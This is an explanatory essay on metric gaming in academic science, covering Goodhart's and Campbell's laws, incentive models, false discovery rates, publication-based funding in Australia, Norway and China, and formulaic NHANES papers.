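# Metric gaming in academic science and what it shows about directing research by measurable proxies

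## Why research is steered by measures, and how a measure can fail

Metric gaming in academic science means raising a count that earns rewards, such as a researcher's number of papers, in ways that do not improve the research. Other common counts are citations, statistically significant results and the h-index, the largest number h such that an author has h papers cited at least h times each. Each of these is a proxy, something countable that universities, funders and journals reward in place of the research quality they hope it indicates. A reward rule, whether written down or only followed in practice, sets how much of the proxy earns money, a post or publication. Researchers can game a metric without intending to deceive anyone. For example, someone who is paid per paper and splits one long paper into two raises the count even if they sincerely think the two short papers read better.

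Economists and social scientists have written about the problem since at least the 1950s, mostly as it affects companies, schools and governments. Computer scientists began studying it later, because a program built to maximise a score can have the same problem.

### Why funders count

A funder that used no proxies and promised to pay for good science on delivery would have to wait a long time to learn whether the science was good. Ideally, a journal would know before accepting a study whether other researchers will be able to replicate it (repeat it and get the same result). *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that nobody has this information at the time, so it cannot inform hiring decisions based on publication lists.

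Universities judge a new paper by its journal's past record. They use the journal impact factor, which is the number of citations to a journal's articles over two years, divided by the number of citable items the journal published in that time. Biagioli (2020), in *Fraud by Numbers*, describes how universities attach this average over older articles to a paper that has just come out and that nobody has cited yet. He estimates that this saves five to eight years of waiting for the paper's own impact to show. The author may have a job or tenure on the strength of the paper well before then.

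Even a funder who waited for the results could seldom judge them. Often only a few specialists can tell whether a proof or an experiment is any good, and many of them know the author or compete with the author for grants. A university president also cannot use their verdicts to compare people across fields, such as a historian judged by historians and a chemist judged by chemists. Universities say they want "excellence", but Biagioli argues that the word means little more than being great at whatever one does, and that indicators have to give it content.

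Most attempts at a discovery fail, which complicates paying researchers by results. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) models the outcome of a job as effort plus luck. A researcher who finds nothing may have been idle, or may have tested a good idea that happened to be false, and the funder sees the same result either way. A contract that pays only for discoveries therefore makes the researcher's income depend largely on luck. In Holmström's model, the best rate of pay for results falls as luck plays a larger part.

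So funders rely on counts, which take little work to produce and which an outsider can check. Biagioli notes that advocates of counting praise its transparency compared with the opaque procedures of peer review. Some governments have even given universities money according to the number of papers they publish.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart met the difficulty in monetary policy. Around 1970, he and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a seemingly stable relation between the British money supply, national income and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue that it could drop its direct limits on bank lending. After it dropped them in 1971, banks competed for deposits by offering much higher interest, and by 1973 the relation had broken down. Other countries had similar trouble, and Goodhart noticed that the relation almost always failed worst for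 whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its indicator.

In *Problems of Monetary Management*, which he first wrote for a 1975 conference, Goodhart (1984) half-jokingly stated this as a law: any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, made a related claim about institutions. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." On this account, the indicator stops being informative and the activity it measures gets worse. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana whose organisers paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test.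 The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on that test. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Manheim (2020) says in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell and Goodhart reached the idea independently, Campbell first.

McIntyre (2000) traces the best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a third writer, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who followed the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her 1997 article was about audit in British universities, so the popular form of the law began as a remark on academic life.

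### What a strong reward does to unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) supplied a mechanism, which both laws lack. Their paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their running example is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores but should also encourage curiosity, which no test measures.

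For a researcher, let t₁ be the effort that goes into producing papers and t₂ the effort that goes into checking them: rerunning the analysis, hunting for errors, putting the data in order for others. The funder pays at a rate a₁ for measured output of papers and at a rate a₂ for measured checking. Effort is tiring, and how tiring depends on the total, so the researcher chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this as large as possible:

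a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

The researcher finds an hour of either task equally burdensome, so they spend every hour on the task with the higher pay rate and will do some of both only if a₁ = a₂. But the funder cannot measure checking and so cannot pay for it, which makes a₂ zero. If the funder wants any checking done, a₁ has to be zero too. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk.

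This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that people will work for a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that a worker enjoys the job up to some number of hours and is willing to divide those hours as the employer prefers. That seems to describe many scientists fairly, but a funder who doubts it has a reason to keep paying for output. The second assumption is that the tasks compete for the same hours, which may not be true. Someone who cleans a dataset carefully to write a paper has already done part of the checking. In the general version of the model, when tasks overlap like this, rewarding the measured task also encourages the unmeasured one. Whether writing papers competes with taking care probably differs from field to field.

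The evidence in the 1991 article comes from business. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where a franchisee pays at most a tenth of sales in royalties and keeps the rest. The manager of an identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee will look after the business because they own its long-term value, while a hired manager on commission might let it run down. This evidence shows how companies set pay, but not how much quality research loses when a funder starts paying by the paper.

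Effort can also go into padding. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström considers a worker who can raise measured output either by real work or by padding, which is worth nothing to the employer. Suppose each activity costs the worker half the square of the effort put into it, and a unit of real work is worth 1. At a pay rate of a, the worker supplies a units of real work and a units of padding, and the two sides together gain a − a². At the full rate of 1 the gain is zero, because the cost of the padding cancels the net gain from the real work. The best rate is one half, which gives a gain of a quarter. If the employer could see real work directly, the gain would be a half. A funder who has only a bad proxy should therefore reward it weakly.

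Another answer is to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. Holmström (1989), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, had already argued that it is particularly costly to mix innovation, which is hard to measure, with routine work, which is easy to measure. An institute could pay its technicians by the sample and its investigators by the year, but it is harder to see how it could separate writing a paper from taking care over it.

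### A measure can fail with nobody gaming it

In these models someone responds to the reward, but a proxy can mislead even when no one does. Suppose that 1,000 researchers apply for a grant, and that their true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A panel gives each of them a score equal to their quality plus an error. The errors are also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, and are independent of quality. No applicant has tried to influence the panel.

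Half of the variance in the scores is then error, and so, on average, is half of any applicant's lead over the field:

expected quality = 100 + ½ × (score − 100)

An applicant with a score of 130 has an expected quality of 115. The highest of the 1,000 scores will be near 146, and the applicant who got it has an expected quality of about 123. The best researcher in the pool has a quality of about 132 and has probably not won. The gap between the winner's score and expected quality widens as the pool grows. With 100 applicants, the top score would be about 135 and the winner's expected quality about 118, a gap of nearly 18 points, compared with 23 points for 1,000 applicants.

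If a second panel scored the winner afresh, it would give a score of about 123 on average. An outsider could discover the problem from this drop from the first panel's score, but the drop appears only if the two panels' errors are independent.

Choosing by score still did some good here, since 123 is well above 100. The funder's only mistake would be to believe the 146. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure ever higher becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long-tailed errors make the law more likely to hold. If a few of the grant panel's scores are far too high, those proposals fill the top of the list, and a stricter cut-off selects for little besides error.

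### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the grant panel's problem *regressional* Goodhart. Anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects on the difference between the proxy and the goal. They consider this the most basic of four variants, and unavoidable because no measure is exact.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches extreme values of a measure, where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Among researchers who publish one to five papers a year, more papers may well mean more work done. But a committee that seeks the country's most prolific researcher might choose someone who publishes eighty papers a year, though nobody carries out that many studies. At that extreme, the count may mostly measure who runs a large laboratory and is listed as an author on all its papers.

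In *causal* Goodhart, the person in charge breaks the link between the measure and the goal by intervening on the measure. Suppose a university notices that its best papers tend to have foreign co-authors, and requires every project to have one. If foreign partners had been joining projects because the projects were strong, the rule raises the number of foreign co-authors without improving the research, even though everyone complies honestly.

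*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Biagioli describes universities that pay productive scholars from elsewhere generous salaries for short visits in order to list those scholars' publications as their own. Among the universities that rose quickly in rankings, he names King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah, which stood above Cambridge in a 2014 mathematics ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the case where the reward itself gives the second party its aim, which they call a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

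*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful, and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, because Goodhart's banks changed what they were doing and the grant applicants did not. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional variant as the easiest to overcome, since someone who knows how noisy the score is can discount it, much as the formula above does. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change is abrupt. There is still a good reason to keep all four variants together when studying science. Only the adversarial variant requires people with interests to protect, so a list without the others would assume from the start that careers are to blame.

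### Significance as a score

In much of science, the p-value determines whether a result gets published. It is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is "significant". At this threshold, a test of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. Many people wrongly take this to mean that only 5% of significant findings are false. The share of significant findings that are false, called the false discovery rate, also depends on the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true and on the studies' statistical power, which is the probability that a study detects an effect that really exists.

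*Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* works through 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80% power:

| | Effect is real | No effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not significant | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 positive findings, 45 (36%) are false, even though no one misbehaved and every test was done correctly. If power is only 30%, which the article calls common in published neuroscience, the studies detect 30 of the true effects and still produce 45 false positives, so 60% of the positive findings are false.

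Colquhoun (2014) put the argument in this form in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, concluding that anyone who claims a discovery at p = 0.05 will be wrong at least 30% of the time. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, reproduced his false discovery rate of 36% but challenged its assumption that only one hypothesis in ten is true. If scientists guess right 55% of the time, the rate falls to about 5%, and the naive reading of p = 0.05 is correct. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, replied that he had been asking about a single result of p = 0.047, for which he put the risk at 26% or more under reasonable assumptions. A result that only just passes the threshold is weaker evidence than the average result that passes it, so the two sides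 were partly answering different questions. The 36% is best read as an illustration for a field that tests unlikely hypotheses, and nobody knows what proportion of tested hypotheses are true in most fields.

The dependence on power matters more here, because researchers choose their sample sizes. *The N-Pact Factor* describes a common belief that power stops mattering once a result is significant, since the study evidently detected something. This belief is wrong about the literature as a whole, but researchers who act on it benefit when significant results are rewarded. By the standard sample-size formula, the participants needed for 1,000 studies at 80% power would be enough for about 3,800 studies at 30% power. If one hypothesis in ten is still true, those studies produce 114 true findings and 171 false ones. Significant results rise from 125 to 285, and the false share rises from 36%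 to 60%. True findings also increase, so a funder that looked only at totals could think the change an improvement, but a reader deciding whether to believe any one paper is worse off. These figures assume no p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting those that reach significance.

### Three causes and how to tell them apart

Career pressure may be the cause when a rewarded measure and the quality of research diverge. Career pressure is the influence a reward rule has on people whose job, income or reputation depends on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's researcher, who stops checking because only papers are rewarded, is under this pressure. It affects only people who know or sense the rule. If career pressure is the cause, behaviour should change soon after the rule does, and most among the people with the most at stake.

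Selection can do similar damage without any such person. Some results, methods or researchers survive because they score well, whatever anyone intended, as happened with the grant panel. The effect can build up over time. A laboratory whose small, cheap studies yield many papers gets more funding and trains more students, who take the same habits to their own laboratories. Selection would continue even if researchers were honest and had secure jobs, because it does not depend on their motives.

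The remaining candidate is a search for high scores with no independent check. One person or program tries many analyses or settings and keeps whichever scores best, and nobody tests the winner on held-out data, meaning data kept away from whoever built or chose the analysis. This is statistically the same as the grant panel example, with analyses in place of applicants and no second panel. It can happen without rivals or a later generation, so the failure should appear even in a single project. It should get worse as the number of attempts grows, and testing the winner on fresh data should reveal it.

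Career pressure, searching through data, and selection by journals are hard to separate among human scientists. A postdoc worried about her next contract may search harder through her data, and a journal may then select what she found. Changing a reward rule while keeping everything else the same gives some evidence about career pressure. Simulated laboratories and AI research agents give another kind of evidence because they have no careers. If the same failure occurs in them, career pressure is not necessary for it. Career pressure could still cause the failure among people, since either of two causes may be enough to produce it.

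## Paying for papers in Australia and China

In the 1990s the Australian government began to fund universities partly by the number of papers they published, but it did not fund hospitals or government research agencies this way. In China, universities paid scientists directly, in some cases more than $100,000 for one paper. The Chinese government ordered universities to stop in 2020.

### What a paper was worth in Australia

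The Australian government set aside about 5% of its operating grants to universities for research and research training. From the start of the 1990s it divided this money by a formula, based at first only on the research income each university had won elsewhere. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and in 1995 the government added publications and graduate students to the formula.

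Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, calculated how much each publication earned a university in 1996. That year, publication counts determined how 12.5% of a A$218.6 million research fund and 5.26% of a A$91.7 million fund for postgraduate awards were divided, a total of A$32.1 million. The universities had 42,259 publications, weighted by type, so each one brought in A$761.

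| Funding year | Money tied to publications | Weighted publications | Value of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | A$32.1 million | 42,259 | A$761 |
| 2000 | A$26.6 million | 24,390 | A$1,089 |
| 2002 | A$88.9 million | 26,877 | A$3,307 |

The value of a publication rose between 1996 and 2000, although there was less money to share, because the number of publication types that counted had fallen from 22 to four: books, book chapters, refereed journal articles and refereed conference papers. By 2002 it had tripled, because the government was distributing much more of its existing research funding by formula. The formula divided a fixed sum, so if every university had published 10% more, each would have received the same amount as before, while a university that published no more than before as the others grew would have lost income.

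Little money depended on publications in the 1990s. They determined roughly a tenth of a fund worth about a twentieth of the operating grant, or around half of one per cent of the grant. The University of Central Queensland complained that collecting and verifying its publications cost more than they earned. Some smaller universities depended on publications more heavily, and in 1999 one received over 40% of its share of the main research fund through them.

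Butler noted in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had "earned" it. Academics at those universities were therefore rewarded under a formula written for institutions, which helps explain how half of one per cent of a grant could change what they did.

### Where the extra papers went

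Butler reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI) rose by 25% in a decade. The SCI is a database of articles and their citations from a selected set of journals. Pressures on universities at the time had led people to expect Australia's share to fall.

For the 2004 chapter, Butler sorted the journals into four equal groups by how often other papers cited their articles, then tracked the Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group. In the 1980s these shares barely moved, apart from a 22% rise in the third group. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, the universities' share rose by 28% in the most-cited journals, 15% in the second group and 55% in the third, and it doubled in the least-cited journals. The formula paid as much for an unremarkable paper in a minor journal as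 for a breakthrough in *Nature*, so one would expect roughly this pattern if academics were looking for the easiest way to publish more.

Butler tested several other possible explanations. A 1988 reform had turned institutes of technology and teaching colleges into universities, but these new universities accounted for less than a third of the growth. Staff numbers rose no faster than they had before. The trend appeared in nearly every field, though it was weaker in physics, where universities increased their share of the most-cited journals by 42%.

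Her best evidence is a comparison with researchers the formula did not cover, who worked at CSIRO (the national research organisation), in hospitals and in government agencies. They published in the same journals, and any change in the database's coverage would have affected them too. None of the three sectors had a turning point in the early 1990s. The comparison is imperfect because CSIRO was seeking more outside income in those years and its share was falling, but it makes a general Australian trend an unlikely explanation.

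A less damaging explanation also fits some of the data. When government auditors checked a university's list, they accepted any journal in the index as peer reviewed, but the university had to prove that every other journal was. This gave academics who published in unindexed local journals a reason to switch to indexed ones, probably starting with those of low impact. Each switch would appear in Butler's data as an extra paper in a low-impact journal, even if the academic was writing no more than before and had chosen a slightly better journal.

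### Did the impact of Australian research fall?

Butler also made the stronger claim that the extra papers had reduced Australia's influence. She measured this by relative citation impact, which is a country's share of the world's citations divided by its share of the world's papers. A country with 2.8% of the papers and 2.5% of the citations scores about 0.9. Australia fell from sixth place among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap between it and ninth place kept widening.

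A shift towards less-cited journals can lower the average in this way even if nobody writes a worse paper. Suppose a university publishes 50 papers in leading journals, with ten citations each, and 50 in minor journals, with two each. The average is six. If it increases the first group by 28% and doubles the second, it will have 64 papers in leading journals and 100 in minor ones. Total citations rise from 600 to 840, but the average drops to about 5.1. Some Australians who saw Butler's data argued that there was little to worry about because the country was also publishing more in the best journals. Butler answered that the government had meant the formula to reward quality, which a count of papers does not measure.

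More than a decade later, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected Butler's conclusion. They argued that Australia increased both its share of the world's papers and the quality of its research after the government introduced evaluation and performance-based funding. They also had trouble finding the decline when they reconstructed her data. They concluded that if this kind of funding affects quality at all, it improves it.

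They found that the average paper's impact had gone up too, so their disagreement with Butler is not just about totals versus averages. But their positive conclusion has the same weakness as Butler's negative one. A longer series shows that Australian papers did better in the years after the formula arrived, but it cannot show that the formula was the cause, and a longer period gives other things more time to change.

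Butler replied in the same year. Purnell (2019) summarises her reply in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings publications*. Her critics had argued that she looked too early for the effects of a mid-decade policy. She answered that universities knew the policy was coming and had begun to respond well before it formally started. She also objected to the assumption that a paper in a low-impact journal must be poor.

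The dates are the weakest part of Butler's case. Australia fell in the ranking between 1988 and 1993, but universities only began reporting their publications in 1993, and publications only entered the formula in 1995. Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, an account of Butler's earlier book on the subject, dates the decline to the second half of the 1980s and adds that citations grew in line with publications in the 1990s.

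Anticipation can explain part of this. The 1996 payments were based on papers from 1993 and 1994, so a university that expected the formula had good reason to start early. It is harder to believe that universities were already responding to it in 1988. Butler's original article blamed a broader "culture of evaluation", and compared two universities that had adopted different ways of managing research in the late 1980s. That explanation fits the dates better, but it is much less specific than a formula with a known start date. If a policy's effect can come several years before the policy, it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the claim that the policy caused it.

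Her own figures also cast doubt on the claim that Australia lost impact because its academics moved to less-cited journals. Between 1981–85 and 1988–92, the universities' share of the least-cited journals fell by 4%, and only the third group grew. The big move into the bottom group came later, after most of the fall in rank had happened.

The *Journal of Informetrics*, which had published the reanalysis, also published comments from other specialists. Hicks called hers *What year?*, after the problem of deciding when a policy should begin to affect what universities produce. In his title, Gläser described the dispute as a fight on "epistemological quicksand". The year before, he and Laudel had written about how hard it is to infer the effects of national policies from national totals. Aagaard and Schneider made a similar point about funding systems of this kind, and *Science of science* (2022),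 a later review, supports their view that cause and effect are hard to separate here. Martin tried to reconcile the two camps and thought van den Besselaar and his colleagues had somewhat overstated Butler's claims.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating journal prestige and citations as the same thing. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, examined Russian regions from 2009 to 2021 and found that more papers per researcher went with more citations per paper, after adjusting for field, but also with a smaller share of papers in top-quarter journals. These are correlations from another country and do not settle what happened in Australia, but they suggest that Butler could have been right about the journals while her critics were right about the citations.

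Australian universities published more once the government counted their papers, the sectors outside the formula did not follow the same pattern, and the growth was greatest in the least-cited journals. The claim that the formula lowered the average impact of Australian research does not fit the dates. Both sides of the dispute measured quality by citations, and nobody reread the papers or repeated the experiments. The Australian case is therefore good evidence that academics respond to a count, but it offers little evidence about whether their research got worse.

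The government itself had accepted the pessimistic view by 1999, when a ministerial discussion paper said the publications component had probably increased volume at the expense of quality and proposed dropping it. The vice-chancellors objected that no other quality measure would work across the whole sector. The government kept the component and two years later greatly increased the money that depended on it.

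### Changing what counts as a paper

Norway decided in the 2000s to pay universities for publications, and the designers of its scheme had read Butler. They sorted journals and book publishers into two levels, with more points for a paper in the upper level. That level was for the leading outlets in each field, which together could account for only about a fifth of the field's publications. Schneider explains in *Publications or Citations* that the designers also divided the points among a paper's authors, so a university with one of the four authors on an article received a quarter of the points.

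Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, found that Norwegian output rose, citation impact stayed level and researchers did not shift towards the lowest-impact journals. They concluded that weighting papers had avoided the Australian outcome. A short reply, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), argued that the study's own evidence contradicted this conclusion.

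The comparison relies on the disputed part of the Australian story. If the formula did not cause Australia's loss of impact, Norway's stable impact needs no special explanation. The contrast in where people published is more convincing, because Butler's evidence on journals held up better than her evidence on citations. Even so, the weighting seems to have prevented harm more than it produced a benefit, since by Schneider's account Norway's international output rose considerably but its citation impact hardly improved.

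Spain had been more selective from the beginning. Since 1989, a national commission had given individual researchers a salary bonus for publishing in roughly the top third of indexed journals in their field. Spanish output in the index then climbed well above its earlier trend. Butler regarded this as a success because Spain had wanted more international papers. Australia's formula, by contrast, had been meant to reward quality.

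Indonesia made no such distinction between kinds of paper, at least at first. Its promotion guidelines from 2012 onwards encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed sources, and treated conference papers much like journal articles, though conference papers are usually shorter and, in most fields, get through review more quickly. Purnell found that the proportion of conference papers in Indonesia's output then rose far above the world norm, unlike in any other South-East Asian country. Indonesia also began to host more of the conferences. He checked the result in three databases and used proportions rather than totals, so that a database adding more conferences would not mislead him. He suggests only that academics might have found this an easier route to promotion, and he did not follow individual careers. But the reward here was promotion itself, and academics produced more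 of the papers that took the least work for the same credit.

### Cash bonuses in China

Chinese universities began judging scientists by how many SCI papers they published in the 1990s. Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022), in *China's Research Evaluation Reform*, say that Nanjing University was first and went on to top the national rankings. Other universities then adopted the same indicators. Many Chinese scholars welcomed counting papers because they thought peer review depended too much on seniority and *guanxi*, or personal connections.

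Chinese universities paid scientists cash bonuses for publishing papers. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected 168 documents setting out the bonus policies of 100 universities between 1999 and 2016. The bonuses ranged from $30 to $165,000 for a paper in an indexed journal, and the average rose over the last ten years of the period. The largest were for papers in *Nature* and *Science*. According to Physics World, the average bonus for one of these papers rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783 in 2016. The average for a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, also a prestigious journal, was $3,513 in 2016. The policy documents list these rates but do not show how many scientists received them.

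So the Chinese reward was steep, whereas the Australian one had been flat. A steep reward can encourage long shots, even if it also leads scientists to write fewer and better papers. At the 2016 averages, a scientist with a 2% chance of getting a paper into *Nature* and a 20% chance with the *Proceedings* would have an expected bonus of about $876 from *Nature* and $703 from the *Proceedings*. It makes sense to try *Nature* first, especially as a rejected author can still send the paper to the *Proceedings*. The scientist loses some time, but much of the burden falls on the editors and referees at *Nature*.

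Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, looked for this kind of effect at *Science* by comparing countries that had introduced rewards for publishing with countries that had not. Cash bonuses were associated with a marked increase in the number of manuscripts a country's scientists submitted, but not with a matching increase in the number accepted. *Science* rejects most submissions and its editors had no stake in the bonuses, so the count of *Science* papers stayed fairly hard to inflate, though the extra submissions still used up reviewers' time. A journal that is less selective, or that earns a fee for each paper it accepts, would offer much less protection against inflation.

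Cash was only one of the rewards. Universities also required SCI papers for doctoral degrees, for hiring and for promotion, and the state gave large sums to a small group of universities that it chose partly by their international publications. Shu and colleagues describe cases where elite papers led to a chair, a deanship or even a university presidency. It would be very hard to separate the bonuses' effect on China's growth in publications from the effects of these other rewards and of research spending, which by 2018 nearly equalled America's. China also had no comparison sector like the Australian hospitals.

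The evidence on misconduct is also hard to interpret. Shu and colleagues report that cases of plagiarism, fake peer review and ghostwritten papers increased along with China's output. China had 490 of the world's 2,061 retracted papers in 2020, more than any other country, and its share of retractions has exceeded its share of publications since 2004. But the excess in 2020 was small, since 490 is 24% of the total and the same article puts China's share of the scientific literature at almost a quarter. Retractions also depend on how hard people look for problems, so they are an uncertain guide to how much bad research there is.

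### The 2020 order

The government had criticised the reliance on paper counts for years, with little effect. In 2018 five national bodies, including the ministries of education and science, told universities not to misuse such indicators, but universities kept using them. At the start of the Covid-19 outbreak, Chinese scientists published evidence in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the virus spread between people. Local health workers learned this from the article, and many people in China accused the scientists of putting a publication ahead of controlling the disease.

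In February 2020 the two ministries ordered institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers. *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (Nature Index, 2020) reported that they also told institutions not to hire or promote anyone solely on the number of their papers or citations. Assessors were to judge instead whether the work was original or useful, and to rely more on expert opinion. Research-intensive universities had until 31 July to revise their rules. Institutions that kept paying for SCI papers would lose funding for special projects. The ministries also wanted at least a third of a researcher's papers to appear in Chinese journals.

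Futao Huang, who studies higher-education policy at Hiroshima University, told Nature Index that China's total output in indexed journals might fall. Instead, Chinese scholars published a record 590,649 papers in 2020 in the Web of Science, the larger database that includes the SCI. But this is weak evidence that the order failed, because many of those papers must have been under way or already submitted before it could have affected anyone.

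Some universities replaced the bonus with points for each SCI paper, which they converted into salary at the end of the year. The order forbade direct payments for individual papers, but these payments were indirect. Of the 31 provincial authorities, 15 forwarded the ministries' text and 16 wrote their own documents, none of which proposed an alternative measure. The education ministry continued to use citation-based indicators to select universities for its main funding programme. Shu and colleagues concluded that, two years on, the order looked more like an attempt to calm public anger than the start of a serious reform.

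Chinese universities were still paying large awards for papers in 2024. Zou (2024), in *1m yuan rewards for papers in top journal spark debate*, reported that two universities of traditional medicine had each given 1 million yuan, about $138,000, to a team that published in *Nature*. One paper was the first in *Nature* from Nanjing University of Chinese Medicine in 70 years, and the other was the first from Guizhou province. The lead scientist in Guizhou has since become a full professor. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Educational Sciences said that a *Nature* paper raises a university's reputation and helps it attract students and government money. A recent PhD graduate told the newspaper that papers were still widely used in awarding funds and professional titles, despite what the authorities had said.

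Two awards are too few to show how common such payments remain. The order was not a very clean test of career pressure, because it targeted one visible reward while universities kept most of their own reasons to want papers and scientists could still publish to win promotion. If behaviour did not change, the bonuses may never have mattered much compared with promotion, or they may have returned as salary. Either way, the case gives little reason to think that a government can undo the effects of a reward rule by banning the payment.

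### More papers, more authors

The number of papers has also grown in countries that did not pay for them. Researchers worldwide published fewer than 1 million papers in 1980 and more than 7 million in 2014. Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, analysed more than 120 million papers and found that papers had become shorter and author lists longer over the decades. They take this as a case of Goodhart's law and conclude that the number of publications no longer works as a measure of success.

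If researchers were responding to pressure to publish by, for example, dividing one study into several papers, their individual output should have risen. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), cited by Fire and Guestrin, followed more than 40,000 researchers across more than a century. Early-career researchers were listed on more papers over time, but they also had more co-authors. After adjusting for co-authorship, Fanelli and Larivière found that the publication rate had not risen overall in any discipline and had declined in most.

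The adjustment matters because a normal count gives every author credit for the whole paper. If three scientists who each write one paper a year start adding one another's names, each will have three papers a year on their CV, though together they still write three. Dividing the credit for each paper by its number of authors brings each scientist's count back to one.

This result is evidence against the simplest complaint about "publish or perish", that scientists each produce more and more papers. The reward rules may still be partly responsible for longer author lists, since adding authors is an easy way to raise each person's paper count. Surveys of biomedical journals have found honorary authors who contributed little. But longer author lists also have legitimate causes. A gravitational-wave detector needs a very large team, and one paper from such a detector lists more than 1,000 authors.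 The average author list tripled between 1900 and 2015, a period that began long before any government paid by the paper. These data include no group of scientists whose reward rule stayed the same, so they can't be used to determine how much of the growth is real collaboration.

Dividing the credit among authors, as Norway did, removes the gain from adding a name, but it also penalizes genuine collaboration, because each additional author reduces what the others' universities receive. *Science of science* reports that Bloch and Schneider examined the Norwegian system and concluded that, for this reason, it may not reward collaboration properly.

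## Many small papers from one health survey

Even when authors share the credit for a paper, as they did in Norway, they can earn more points by splitting one study into several papers. Four authors who turn one article into three earn three times as many points in total. Editors use the term "salami slicing" for dividing the results of one study or dataset into as many papers as possible. In a newer form, seen since about 2021, many separate teams publish small papers from the same public dataset, the US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES).

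### When one study can become several papers

Some studies ought to produce more than one paper. A national survey covers both teeth and kidneys, and few readers want both in the same article. Trials are harder to judge. *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* argues that all of a trial's important results belong in one paper, but accepts that there can be good reasons to split them, in which case the first paper should mention the other outcomes and any plan to publish them elsewhere. One team published its main results without doing this, then published similar secondary results four months later.

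When two papers report the same evidence, a reader may take the second as confirmation of the first, and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one estimate, may count the same patients twice. In 1997, Tramèr and colleagues examined trials of ondansetron, a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery. They found 19 trials comparing one dose with a placebo, and six further reports that repeated three of those trials without making this clear. When each trial was counted once, doctors had to treat 6.4 patients to prevent one from vomiting, but including the six duplicate reports lowered that number to 4.9 and made the drug look more effective.

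The drug looked better because the trials reported more than once were the ones with the strongest results. If researchers had picked trials to report again at random, the pooled estimate would have looked too precise but would not have been biased. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* still uses the 23% overestimate of the drug's effect as its main example of the harm.

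The harm is often smaller. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* found that 6.9% of meta-analyses by Korean authors included duplicates. The duplicates raised the average effect from 2.01 to 2.14 in one meta-analysis and made no difference in another. Cochrane, which sets standards for medical reviews, requires reviewers to group reports by study so that each study counts once, but this works only if reviewers can tell which reports share patients.

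### The template

In each two-year cycle of NHANES, survey staff recruit about 10,000 new participants, interview and examine them, and collect samples for laboratory tests. The latest cycle has more than 700 variables, and anyone can download the data for free.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) collected papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition in this survey. For such a paper, researchers choose one exposure, such as vitamin D in the blood, one disease, such as depression, and a span of survey years. They then estimate how the odds of the disease vary with the exposure, usually adjusting for factors such as age, sex and smoking. To write another paper, they need only change the exposure or the disease. One group sent two papers on body shape to two journals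 at the same time, one about calcium in the aorta and the other about cognitive impairment, and both were accepted.

| Year of publication | Papers found |
|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 25 in total |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

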